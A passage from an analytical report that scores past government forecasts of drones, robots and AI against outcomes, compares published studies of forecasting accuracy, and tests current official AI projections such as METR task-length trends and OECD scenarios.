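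| RAND: robots look and move in very human ways | 2020 | XPeng's humanoid, 2025, on a generous reading | Cannot be scored | Late |
| RAND: no robotic scientists on sale at scale | 2020 | Laboratory prototypes only | Cannot be scored | Met |
| RAND: hands-free computing "uncertain" | 2020 | Rating commits to neither outcome | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| RAND: software "likely never" captures nuances of language | Never | Language models, by 2023 | Cannot be scored | Not met |
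| Disruptive technologies: service robots may affect US power | 2025 | Wording too vague | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| *Global Trends 2025*: robots "may" be able to take over low-skill service jobs | 2025 | Some cleaning and carrying | Cannot be scored | Not met |
| British technology report: strong opportunities for growth | 2020s | Wording too vague | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
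| *Global Trends 2030*: technological change accelerates | 2030 | No measure given | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| British defence report: automation changes work | 2045 | No measure given | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |

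## Which kinds of forecast came true, and which errors recur

The eight cases and the refuelling forecast contain 79 separate statements. Some earlier tables scored one statement under two or three readings, but the count below uses only the strictest. Each cell gives the figure for the end of the tenth year after publication, then the figure for December 2026.

| Type of statement | Number | Met | Late | Not met | Cannot be scored |
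|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and component trends | 6 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| Single tasks and demonstrations | 10 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 8 / 7 |
| Fielded missions and systems | 16 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 7 / 9 | 6 / 3 |
| Fleet, share and market numbers | 14 | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 7 | 6 / 4 |
| Legal and policy dates | 7 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 4 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Public adoption | 18 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 5 / 8 | 7 / 3 |
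| Broad AI and robot capability | 8 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 8 / 4 |
| All | 79 | 11 / 15 | 7 / 10 | 21 / 30 | 40 / 24 |

Forecasts of single tasks include refuelling in flight and finding targets under trees. Forecasts of demonstrations include the dated levels of the Air Force's autonomy scale. Forecasts of public adoption cover civilian products and services, from level 3 cars to robot nurses.

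By December 2026, the outcomes of 55 of the 79 statements were known. Fifteen of these came true on time (27 percent), ten came true late and 30 did not come true.

The sample is small. It is also not random, because the statements come from well-known documents and were easier to check than most. They are not independent either, since the cancellation of J-UCAS, the Pentagon's combat drone, accounts for at least three of the misses. Even if they were 55 independent random draws, 15 successes would fit an underlying success rate anywhere from about 17 to 40 percent. The loosest readings would add three successes. Given this uncertainty, only very large differences between the types of forecast are meaningful.

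The 15 successes are also less impressive than they look:

- Three predicted that something would not happen, such as a car that drives itself everywhere before the 2020s.
- Three were fleet numbers that the real fleets exceeded, two of them by a factor of ten or more.
- Two described things that were already happening somewhere when the forecast came out, such as drones collecting signals intelligence.
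- Seven predicted something new that then arrived by the date.

Four of those seven were about information processing: supercomputers that match an estimate of the brain's speed, cheap processors that do the same, image search by example, and automatic translation. The other three were level 3 cars, driverless tractors, and Army aircraft that can fly with or without a crew.

### What earlier studies found

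Researchers have checked much larger sets of forecasts, and their success rates run from 14 to 76 percent.

The highest figure, an average score of 0.76 out of 1, comes from Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army's research laboratory. They took 81 statements about warfare in 2020 from sources as different as a think-tank report and a novel. Ten Army raters each judged only the statements in their own fields, so each statement received between four and ten ratings. When raters disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the best-informed raters and to clear published evidence.

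Forecasts about information technologies (sensing, command, cyber and electronic warfare) had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical technologies (weapons, protection and vehicles). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Forecasts about weapons that fire at targets in plain view did worst, at 0.50. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025), a paper for the NATO Defense College, restates the earlier result as "76% or better" and does not report a second study.

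Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) had found a similar gap in forecasts from 1967, when Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely before 2000. Its panel of technologists and futurists rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50 percent in any other field. Albright suggested that this field was easier to forecast because steady trends in the cost and power of computers were already visible in 1967.

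The lowest figure comes from Fye et al., a study for the Pentagon by the consultancy Tauri Group. Kott and Perconti report that it found success rates of 38 to 39 percent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 percent for longer ones, under the 30 percent rule. Forecasts based on numbers were more accurate than forecasts based on opinion. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when.

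The Tauri Group enlarged the sample in a 2012 report. According to New Space Economy, a site about the space industry, the report drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and verified 1,055 of them. Short-term forecasts were again the most accurate.

This pattern did not hold in the follow-up for Open Philanthropy. Mullins verified 435 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, under the same 30 percent rule, and 152 (35 percent) succeeded. The success rate was 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 36 percent beyond that. Technology forecasts alone succeeded 37 percent of the time. Random guessing within the same limits would have succeeded 21 percent of the time. One of the 16 documents was an earlier edition of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends*, and the only forecast in it that the researchers could verify failed.

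The study most like the cases here is Lyons, Chait and Willcox's *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008). It evaluates the National Academies' *STAR 21* (1992), which forecast the technology that would be ready within 10 to 15 years, for use in Army systems by 2020. Senior Army scientists judged 104 topics and found about a quarter of the predictions right and about a quarter too optimistic. Just under a quarter of the topics were developments the forecasters had missed, and about two dozen were predictions that were wrong. Only a handful had underestimated progress. *STAR 21* received a C overall and a C for its section on computing, AI and robotics.

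| Study | Forecasts | Judges | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s, for 2020 | Ten Army scientists | Tested, on sale or in experimental use anywhere by 2020 | 0.76 |
| Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100 from 1967, for 2000 | Panel of technologists and futurists | Judged good and timely | Under 50 percent |
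| Fye et al. | 310 | Consultants | Event within 30 percent of the horizon | 38 to 39 percent up to ten years, 14 percent beyond |
| Mullins | 435, ten years or more ahead | Consultants | Event within 30 percent of the horizon | 35 percent |
| Lyons and colleagues | 104 topics from 1992 | Army scientists | Expert opinion | About a quarter right |

### Why 76 percent and 14 percent can both be right

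The two figures come from different tests. Kott and Perconti asked whether a technology existed by 2020, while Fye et al. asked whether it arrived at about the predicted time. In 1991 the novelist Ralph Peters predicted that armies would use drones as scouts in 2020. American drones were scouting over Afghanistan in 2001, so the forecast was entirely true by Kott and Perconti's test. The 30 percent rule allows an error of 8.7 years on a 29-year horizon, so scouting drones had to appear between 2011 and 2028. The forecast failed under that rule because they appeared ten years before the window opened.

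Conversely, a weapon first ready in 2023 would fail Kott and Perconti's test but pass the other one.

Kott and Perconti's test is also easier to pass because it counts foreign and experimental systems. Their raters mostly gave full marks to the forecasts that a tank or gun would operate unmanned and that a robot vehicle would scout, though the US Army still had neither in routine service in 2026. The missed 2005 forecast that drones would attack air defences would count as a success under their test, because Israel's Harpy, a drone that dives at enemy radars, was on sale well before 2010.

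The choice of statements matters too. Among the 81 is "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield", which was an easy prediction in 1999. Others contradict each other. One statement has electromagnetic guns on aerial gunships and another has none on any ground or air platform, so at least one was likely to come true. This is why Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* criticizes such studies for rarely having a baseline. Without knowing how well a simple guess would have done, readers can't tell whether a forecaster was skilful or just picked easy questions.

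Kott and Perconti removed qualifiers such as "possible" from the forecasts they scored. This gave cautious forecasts full credit when they came true, even though "possible" committed the forecaster to very little. It probably did not inflate the overall result much, because cautious forecasts also lost marks when they did not come true.

A more obvious worry is that the raters were judging technologies their own laboratories had worked on. But working for the Army does not seem to be enough to make a rater generous, since Army scientists also graded *STAR 21* and gave it a C.

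The horizons also barely overlap, since Fye et al. excluded forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, whereas all of Kott and Perconti's looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Mullins included such long-range forecasts and found no decline in accuracy. Part of the reason may be that a 30 percent timing allowance gives a ten-year forecast three years of leeway but a 25-year forecast seven and a half. The 14 percent figure therefore looks low even under its own rule, and 35 percent is probably a better guide to how often long-range forecasts get the timing roughly right.

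The measured success rate of expert surveys depends heavily on the scoring rule. In Mullins's sample, only 16 percent of forecasts from expert opinion succeeded, but almost all of them came from one 1964 RAND survey, so the figure is weak evidence about experts in general. Japan's surveys used the same kind of method, and two thirds or more of their early statements came true at least in part. Japan's checkers counted a forecast as correct if the technology existed, while Mullins also required it to arrive around the predicted time.

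### Complete systems came late

The clearest error in the pooled table is optimism about whole military systems. Eleven statements forecast that US forces would have a new system or mission in service by a date that has now passed. Two came true late, and nine had not come true by December 2026.

Working prototypes often appeared on time or early, but the forecasters underestimated the years of testing, production and training needed before routine use. The X-47B took on fuel in flight in 2015, the last year of the forecast range, but no drone that receives fuel in flight has entered routine service. A Japanese robot lifted a person from a bed into a wheelchair 16 years before METI, Japan's industry ministry, expected such machines in homes, and homes still do not have them.

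Forecasters may have expected events too early more often than some of the larger studies suggest. Fye et al. and Mullins both report that forecasters were as likely to expect events too late as too early. But Mullins could measure an error in years only for the 236 of about 420 events that had happened. The calculation left out the other 44 percent, and an event that has still not happened is usually one that the forecaster expected too soon, so the errors may look more balanced than they are. The Army scientists who reviewed *STAR 21* found far more topics where the forecasters had been too optimistic than too cautious.

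Some systems arrived earlier than forecast or were not forecast at all. Driverless taxis reached Phoenix ten years before the date a European forecast gave for cities, British soldiers had nano drones 13 years before the date in the US Army's plan, and the Air Force armed the Predator, a step no roadmap had forecast. In each case someone adapted an existing machine, used parts from a mass market, or limited the places where the machine had to work. The roadmaps' tendency to give dates that were too early applies mainly to large systems designed from scratch.

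### Numbers were too low for cheap devices and too high for expensive ones

Ten of the 14 statements about fleets, shares and markets can be scored. Three count as met, all of them too low, and the other seven were too high and count as not met.

The forecasts that proved too low were about drones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) underestimated the American drone fleet in forecasts made before commercial drone flights were routinely legal, and the Pentagon's 2001 planners left hand-launched aircraft out of their count. Cheap devices spread faster than official planners expect partly because buyers don't need a budget line for them. Falling prices in the phone industry, which drone planners did not control, also helped.

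The seven forecasts that were too high include those for Japan's care robot market, South Korea's robot industry and the share of unmanned vehicles in the US Army. These machines were expensive, not yet able to do the job, or both. Five of the seven were goals, so they may have expressed hopes more than predictions.

The FAA's record after 2016 shows that forecasts for cheap technology are not always too low. Once drones had become popular, the agency forecast too many commercial ones by 2020, and its forecasts of hobby drones and annual sales were further off. Its forecasters seem to have corrected for the earlier error by extrapolating from the first years of a boom. Forecasts were too low before a market existed, when there were no past figures to extrapolate from.

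### New machines in old roles

The Pentagon's 2005 mission chart gave drones the jobs of existing piloted aircraft, such as tankers and fighters. European planners similarly expected automated driving to arrive in private cars, and Japanese officials pictured robots doing nurses' lifting.

Some of the most useful machines had roles that were hard to find on lists of existing jobs. The scientists who reviewed *STAR 21* complained that it had modelled the future of Army robots on smart mines and missed robots that deal with roadside bombs or enter caves, as well as teams of robots and soldiers. Thousands of those bomb robots later went to Iraq and Afghanistan. Cheap drones that a soldier flies into a vehicle, and taxis that drive themselves only within one city, also fit badly into such lists.

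An organisation that asks its members what they need, as the Pentagon asked its commanders, tends to hear about the work they already do. Regens, Uttley and Vandepeer give a broader reason in *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future*. Armed forces build doctrine and training around the equipment they own, and their habits limit how they use anything new. Their main example is the First World War, when few commanders saw that aircraft and tanks might be more than novelties.

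The evidence that forecasters missed new roles is weaker than the evidence that systems arrived late, because nobody can count the roles that forecasters failed to imagine. Some plans to use drones in existing roles also worked. The Navy's Triton patrols the sea beside piloted aircraft, much as planners intended in 2005, and the MQ-25 will serve as a tanker. A few planners also foresaw new roles. The Pentagon's 2013 roadmap described the expendable Switchblade drone, and Dokic and colleagues warned that robotics might produce driverless cars sooner than the car industry would. Each document included the new idea but left it out of its main timetable.

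### Did programme owners inflate their forecasts?

The Army scientists interviewed about *STAR 21* thought such studies worth doing because they helped justify plans and budgets to Army leaders. They said they learned nothing new from the studies, since they already knew their fields. Lyons, Chait and Valdes (2009), in *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense*, add that the Army sent a summary of *STAR 21* to every general officer and that the study gave budget proposals "additional credibility". They also list bias and conflicts of interest on the committees as reasons forecasts go wrong, since members may push their own specialities.

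The FAA has a comparable conflict of interest, because it licenses commercial space launches and is also legally required to encourage them. New Space Economy's *FAA's Problem of Overestimated Launch Demand Forecasts* (2026) argues that this conflict makes optimism likely enough to need checking, though it does not prove that the agency inflates its figures on purpose.

An office that sets a goal usually has a stake in the result, so comparing goals and plans with plain forecasts is a rough test of whether such a stake makes dates less reliable. Of the 19 goals and plans that can be scored, two were met (11 percent), compared with 13 of the 36 forecasts (36 percent). The gap fits that idea, but it is not evidence of dishonesty, because a minister may set a hard target on purpose and several of the 13 successful forecasts were easy.

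Other evidence suggests that advocacy did not cause the errors. Officials forecast only a tenth of the drones that Americans went on to register, which they would not have done if they had wanted to exaggerate. The Pentagon's 2001 planners were promoting unmanned aircraft, yet they correctly predicted that their own combat drone would not be in service before 2010. RAND and the National Intelligence Council had no stake in promoting robots and still missed most of what mattered about AI. Fye et al. found that forecasts from government documents succeeded about as often as forecasts from other sources.

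Advocacy probably explains some prominent misses, such as the Army's belief that it could finish developing most of the immature technologies for Future Combat Systems in three years. But it is a weak explanation for the misses in general.

### Dates that roll forward

In successive Pentagon roadmaps, the last date given for drone swarms slipped by about a year for each year that passed. The FAA has also moved its fleet forecasts to later dates. Forecasts in other fields have the same problem. *People make bad forecasts, then they move on* (2020), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, criticises the US Department of Transportation for repeating projections after the data had refuted them. The writer thought this was worse than making the original bad forecast.

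Moving a date is not always a fault, though, because forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new. Kott and Perconti cite research on innovative technologies that found frequent revisions improve accuracy. But a new edition should explain why the date changed. The FAA's forecasts improved after 2016 partly because it had actual registration data, and it published each new starting figure. The Pentagon's planners rarely compared a new date with the old one.

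Planners did not always revise dates when they should have. The Pentagon's 2005 planners kept nine of the 2001 capability dates inside their new windows, even though four years of war had transformed the demand for drones. Planners often postponed distant and difficult goals such as swarms and air combat, but they also simply copied some earlier dates, which a reader can mistake for confidence in the forecast.

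### Vague wording

In December 2026, 24 of the 79 statements still could not be scored. The reasons differ:

| Reason | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clear event or threshold | 12 | Demonstrate "level 6" autonomy |
| No closing date | 4 | Loyal wingmen "beyond 2020" |
| No published figures to compare | 4 | Robots' share of assembly work in Japan |
| Forecast date still to come | 4 | Drones take over airlift |

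The first 16 statements, a fifth of the total, have no verdict because of their wording. The true share in the documents must be higher, because the selection favoured sentences that looked checkable. The share is highest in the general foresight reports, where four of the eight statements about broad AI and robot capability still have no verdict.

Vague forecasts also improve a forecaster's reputation because they can't be proven wrong. Studies of accuracy drop them, so the published accuracy rates cover only the clearest forecasts. Mullins excluded very few forecasts for their wording but could not verify 43 percent of the rest, partly for lack of good evidence. Government forecasts also need more interpretation, which gives the person checking them more influence over the result.

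A planner who writes that a technology "could" be ready in 2015 may honestly think the chance is one in three, but readers can't tell whether "could" means a third or nine tenths. Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasts rarely state a probability and that many include no plan for checking them later. Without such a plan, forecasters have little reason to choose their words carefully. Precise forecasts can also be wrong, as the forecast of 1,000-gigahertz processors by 2013 was.

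### Omissions

Success rates cannot account for technologies that forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not test for such omissions, which they call as serious as false predictions.

One of the studies' most consistent findings is that forecasts about information technology do best by the usual measure, but counting omissions may reverse it. *STAR 21*'s worst omissions were in information technology. It did not foresee the World Wide Web, the spread of personal computers connected to it, or wireless communication. The six foresight reports of 2006 to 2014 described better sensors and more data, but none named general-purpose language models. Forecasters can easily extend a trend in processor speed, but they can't predict from it what people will do with the processors.

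An omission counts clearly against the forecasters only if the technology already worked, as machine learning did in 2006 and hand-launched drones did in 2001. Other omissions are too easy to criticize in hindsight. In 2006 nobody could have named everything that might matter in 2026, and the specialists of the time did not foresee language models either.

Whether a forecast looks correct can also depend on when it is checked. *STAR 21* expected the Army to use neural networks. In 2008 the reviewers correctly noted that these "have not taken hold, at least not in the Army". Four years later neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, and Ukrainian drones now use them to follow targets. The forecast was badly timed, but the reviewers' finding would have misled anyone who took it as a reason to stop following neural networks.

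### Budgets and policy, or technology?

Officials can answer most of these criticisms by arguing that the technology was ready but governments decided not to buy it. Kott and Perconti took this argument seriously enough that their test did not require a technology to have been fielded, and they thought wars and politics should be forecast separately.

Sorting the 30 unmet statements into rough categories gives some idea of how many this explanation covers. The categories are matters of judgement, and several statements could be placed in a different one.

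| Main cause | Misses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The technology was not ready | 11 | Future Combat Systems, level 4 on motorways, household robots |
| Money, policy or procedure | 4 | Drones that refuel in flight, a replacement for the Reaper |
| Both | 9 | Combat drones against air defences, the carrier tanker, instrument flight in European airspace |
| Too few buyers | 5 | Japan's robot markets, US commercial drones in 2020 |
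| The event happened although the forecast ruled it out | 1 | Software that handles the nuances of language |

Money and policy contributed to 13 of the 30 misses, and unready technology to 20. The official excuse, that money and policy were to blame, is strongest for military aircraft. The Pentagon cancelled J-UCAS while its prototypes were flying well, and the Navy retired the X-47B just after it had refuelled in flight. The excuse is weak for home robots and private self-driving cars. Japan's government spent money on care robots and wanted more of them. Germany legalised level 4 vehicles in approved areas in 2021, but nobody is known to sell a private car that can drive itself at that level.

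Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, argues that the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems, the best-known cancelled programme, was still decades away. To show that such predictions are possible, he plotted the energy that weapons from the longbow to the tank can deliver, relative to their weight and the time they take. This figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. The trend is strikingly regular, but it covers only firepower, and much of the Army's trouble came from software, networks and vehicle weight. The auditors' finding that most of the critical technologies were immature when development began is more direct evidence. Robert Scales, who led the studies behind the programme, put the delay at about 12 years rather than decades.

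Budgets and technology are also hard to separate. Immature technology makes a programme slower and more expensive, and then a minister cancels it for its cost. The estimated cost of Future Combat Systems had roughly doubled by the time the Pentagon ended it, and someone reading only the budget papers might record the cancellation as a spending decision. Funding also affects technical progress, because a system finishes testing only if somebody pays for the tests. Kott and Perconti's rule, which ignores whether any army bought a technology, therefore doesn't remove politics altogether. Even so, physical technologies scored only 0.65 under that rule, which is hard to blame on procurement.

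Budgets sometimes made forecasts wrong because extra money brought systems into use earlier than predicted. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon spent about as much on drones in four years as its planners had expected to spend in ten. Budget changes can explain why some systems never arrived and why others arrived in far larger numbers than planned, but they don't excuse the errors, because the roadmaps were meant to help officials decide what to buy. Roadmap writers knew that their dates depended on future budgets, yet they rarely gave a second date in case the money did not come.

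## What the record implies for today's official AI forecasts

Governments still publish dates for autonomous machines, and they now publish trends and scenarios for AI software as well. The old roadmaps are a useful guide to the dates but a poor guide to the trends and scenarios, because recent forecasts of AI software have mostly underestimated how fast it would improve.

### Eight statements to check

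*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the statement with the widest backing. The countries at the 2023 AI safety summit in Bletchley, England, asked for the report series. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed and controlled the content.

Their main dated projection extends a trend that METR, a non-profit, measures by testing AI models. METR rates a task by how long a skilled person needs to finish it, then works out the longest tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For software tasks, that length had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, AI would finish software projects that take a skilled person hours by 2027-28, and days by 2030. The Pentagon's planners also projected dates from trend lines in 2001,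 using trends for processors.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, with eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. AISI wrote that its findings "should not be read as a forecast". Yet the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists informing policy decisions among their uses, and ministers can hardly base policy on a trend without assuming something about how it will develop.

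*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, draws on expert interviews and trend lines to set out four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios range from AI with roughly the abilities of late 2025 to systems that match or surpass people at mental work. The paper treats all four as plausible and gives none a probability. The OECD does not treat the paper as its official view.

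The other five statements concern machines, laws and adoption:

- The US Air Force wants its first collaborative combat aircraft, drones that accompany piloted fighters, in service by the end of the decade.
- The FAA forecasts 540,845 commercial drones in the United States in 2030.
- Britain plans to bring its Automated Vehicles Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.
- Japan aims for around 10 million AI robots by 2040.
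- China's State Council set a goal in August 2025 that new AI devices and agents should reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

| Statement | Method | Date | Older type it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| International experts: AI finishes software projects lasting days | Trend line | 2030 | Computing trend |
| AISI: hacking tasks double in length every eight months | Its own tests | None | Computing trend |
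| OECD: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates | Interviews and trend lines | 2030 | Scenario |
| US Air Force: first collaborative combat aircraft in service | Programme schedule | End of the decade | Fielded military system |
| FAA: 540,845 commercial drones | Registration counts | 2030 | Fleet number |
| Britain: self-driving law fully in force | Government timetable | 2027 | Legal date |
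| Japan: 10 million AI robots | Policy target | 2040 | Market number |
| China: 70 percent, then 90 percent, penetration | Policy target | 2027, 2030 | Market number |

### Adjusting the date of a combat drone

The Air Force's date is the kind of forecast that the old roadmaps got most wrong. Of eleven older forecasts that US forces would have a new system or mission in service, none came true on time.

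Delays are easier to compare as a share of the original schedule, since a two-year delay matters more in a four-year programme than in a twenty-year one. Three of the older programmes have the dates needed to calculate this share.

| Programme | Schedule | Length in years | Slip in years | Slip as a share of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triton patrol drone | August 2005 to end of 2015 | 10.4 | 7.6, to August 2023 | 0.7 |
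| MQ-25 tanker drone | August 2018 to end of 2024 | 6.3 | 4.2, to February 2029 as now planned | 0.7 |
| Future Combat Systems | November 2002 to end of 2008 | 6.1 | 6.0, to December 2014, then cancelled | 1.0 |

The Air Force chose two companies to build prototypes of its new drone in April 2024. If "the end of the decade" means 31 December 2030, the schedule runs 6.7 years. A slip of 0.7 times that length would add 4.7 years and move the date to September 2035.

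The uncertainty is large. The highest share in the table, 1.0, gives September 2037. The lowest reasonable share, about 0.4, gives September 2033. It comes from counting the Triton's early operating capability in May 2020 instead of the Navy's formal declaration three years later. If the decade ends in December 2029, the central estimate moves earlier, to about the start of 2034. Three programmes are too few for a proper confidence interval, and one of them is still being delayed.

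The calculation also assumes that the aircraft enters service. Nine of the eleven older systems and missions had not done so by December 2026. Several of those nine failed together when the Pentagon cancelled one programme, J-UCAS, so the record does not mean that the new drone has a nine-in-eleven chance of failing. But a planner who allowed a one-in-three chance of cancellation would not be especially pessimistic.

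Some evidence supports a smaller adjustment. Both companies flew a prototype within 18 months of winning the work, the drones are meant to be cheaper than fighters, and Australian and Turkish drones have shown that an uncrewed aircraft can shoot down a target. The early flights are weak evidence, because the J-UCAS prototypes also flew well and the older programmes lost most of their time after the first flights. The price matters more, since J-UCAS grew too large to save money. If the programme survives, the earlier half of the range, 2033 to 2035, looks more likely than the later half.

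### Where the same arithmetic fails

The errors in the FAA's past drone fleet forecasts are no reason to change the 2026 edition, which predicts growth of 27 percent in five years. The agency's forecasts since 2016 have been 40 to 50 percent too high, measured against valid registrations, but the ones that failed predicted much faster growth. The 2018 edition predicted that the fleet would quadruple in five years. Dividing the new forecast for 2030 by 1.4 to correct for the old error would give about 386,000 drones, fewer than the 424,516 registered at the end of 2025, and nothing suggests that the fleet is about to shrink.

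Legal dates need a modest correction. None of the legal and policy dates with known outcomes was met on time, and the rules that came late were typically about two years late. The same delay would move Britain's date to 2029. When Parliament passed the act, ministers spoke of self-driving vehicles on British roads by 2026, so the date has already moved once. A late law may not delay the first services, though, because pilots can start before it takes effect.

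The Japanese and Chinese targets are goals, and only two of the 19 older goals and plans that can be scored were met. That is a reason to doubt the new targets, but it doesn't provide a more accurate forecast. Whether they are met also depends heavily on definitions. The loose definition of a robot that Japanese officials suggested in 2015 would make 10 million easy to reach. China's percentage is less clearly defined, since "penetration" could mean the share of people who own a phone with an AI assistant or the share of firms that rely on AI agents every day.

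### AI software has outrun its forecasts

Anyone who applied the lesson of the aircraft programmes to AI software in 2025, and added years to every date, would have done badly.

Hobbs and colleagues gave a growth rule for each of their scenarios, so the rules can be tested. By their figures, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete 26-minute software tasks with 80 percent success. In May 2026 METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 186 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That increase takes 2.8 doublings. The table starts each rule in August 2025 with a first doubling of seven months.

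| Scenario | Rule for software tasks | Reaches 3 hours 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the starting length | Never |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last | October 2027 |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | April 2027 |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last | February 2027 |
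| Measured by METR | | May 2026 |

Even the fastest scenario was nine months too slow. That is awkward for scenarios meant to span everything plausible, though the software figures were only one input. Hobbs and colleagues also covered robots, creativity and social skills in their scenarios, and they called the 10 percent "relatively arbitrary".

The measurement is rough as well. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that few of METR's tasks are very long, so the results for the best models have wide margins of error. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, could finish 12-hour tasks half the time, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the Mythos figure were too high by the same proportion as the low end of that range implies for Opus 4.6, the true length would be about 82 minutes. The accelerating scenario would take 11 months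 to reach that length and AI took nine, so the conclusion would still hold, but by a much smaller margin.

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, expected the best model to finish 24-hour tasks half the time by the end of the year. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

The international experts' projection became outdated just as quickly. It expected AI to complete software tasks lasting several hours in 2027-28, but AI arguably did so in May 2026, three months after publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a panel that gave AI an even chance of scoring 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems with known answers. AI had scored 94 percent by September 2026. That forecast counts as met under the four verdicts used for the old roadmaps, but it failed under Fye and colleagues' 30 percent rule because the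 event came more than two years before the window opened.

The experts also listed mathematics problems that need new insight among the things AI could not do in early 2026. By October, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

AISI's trend also went out of date within months. In November, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) revised that to 4.7 months, based on a February estimate, and two newer models then beat both trends. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

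### Who was too slow, and by how much

The broadest scoring of recent forecasts is Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

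Some of the misses were large:

- Todd himself forecast 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most people expected. The score had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025.
- He forecast 23 percent on a hard programming test by the end of 2026, and AI scored 53 percent a year early.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.
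- In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030 and he chose the questions, many of which are benchmarks, where AI does best. But he also reports evidence on the other side. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 now looks too high. Events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment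 or economic output.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey supports Todd's conclusion and doesn't depend on his choice of questions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. Their median answers were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. METR published the Mythos result while the survey was open, so the typical respondent in effect forecast almost no progress for the rest of the year.

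The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. Extrapolating from the Mythos result at the old doubling time of seven months gives a date of about the end of February 2027. Respondents may have expected the trend to slow, doubted that results on the longest tasks would hold up, or answered before seeing the new figure.

The panel's best-known result can't be scored yet. Experts thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed, and their median date, assuming that happened, was 2050. Superforecasters said 2047. To qualify, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A panel could be right about that date and still predict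 advances in programming years too late.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged exponential growth. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20, so a forecaster who expects 12 after 10 will guess far too low. Both mistakes are easy to correct, and Todd says his later forecasts were better.

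Putting the latest measurement into a forecast's original formula and recalculating the date is a better correction than moving every AI date earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracked published forecasts of human-level AI and found that forecasters mostly moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that electricity supply may begin to limit the growth of training around 2030, possibly followed by chips and data. AI software projections more than about six months old probably need recalculating before anyone plans around them.

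### From aircraft to downloads

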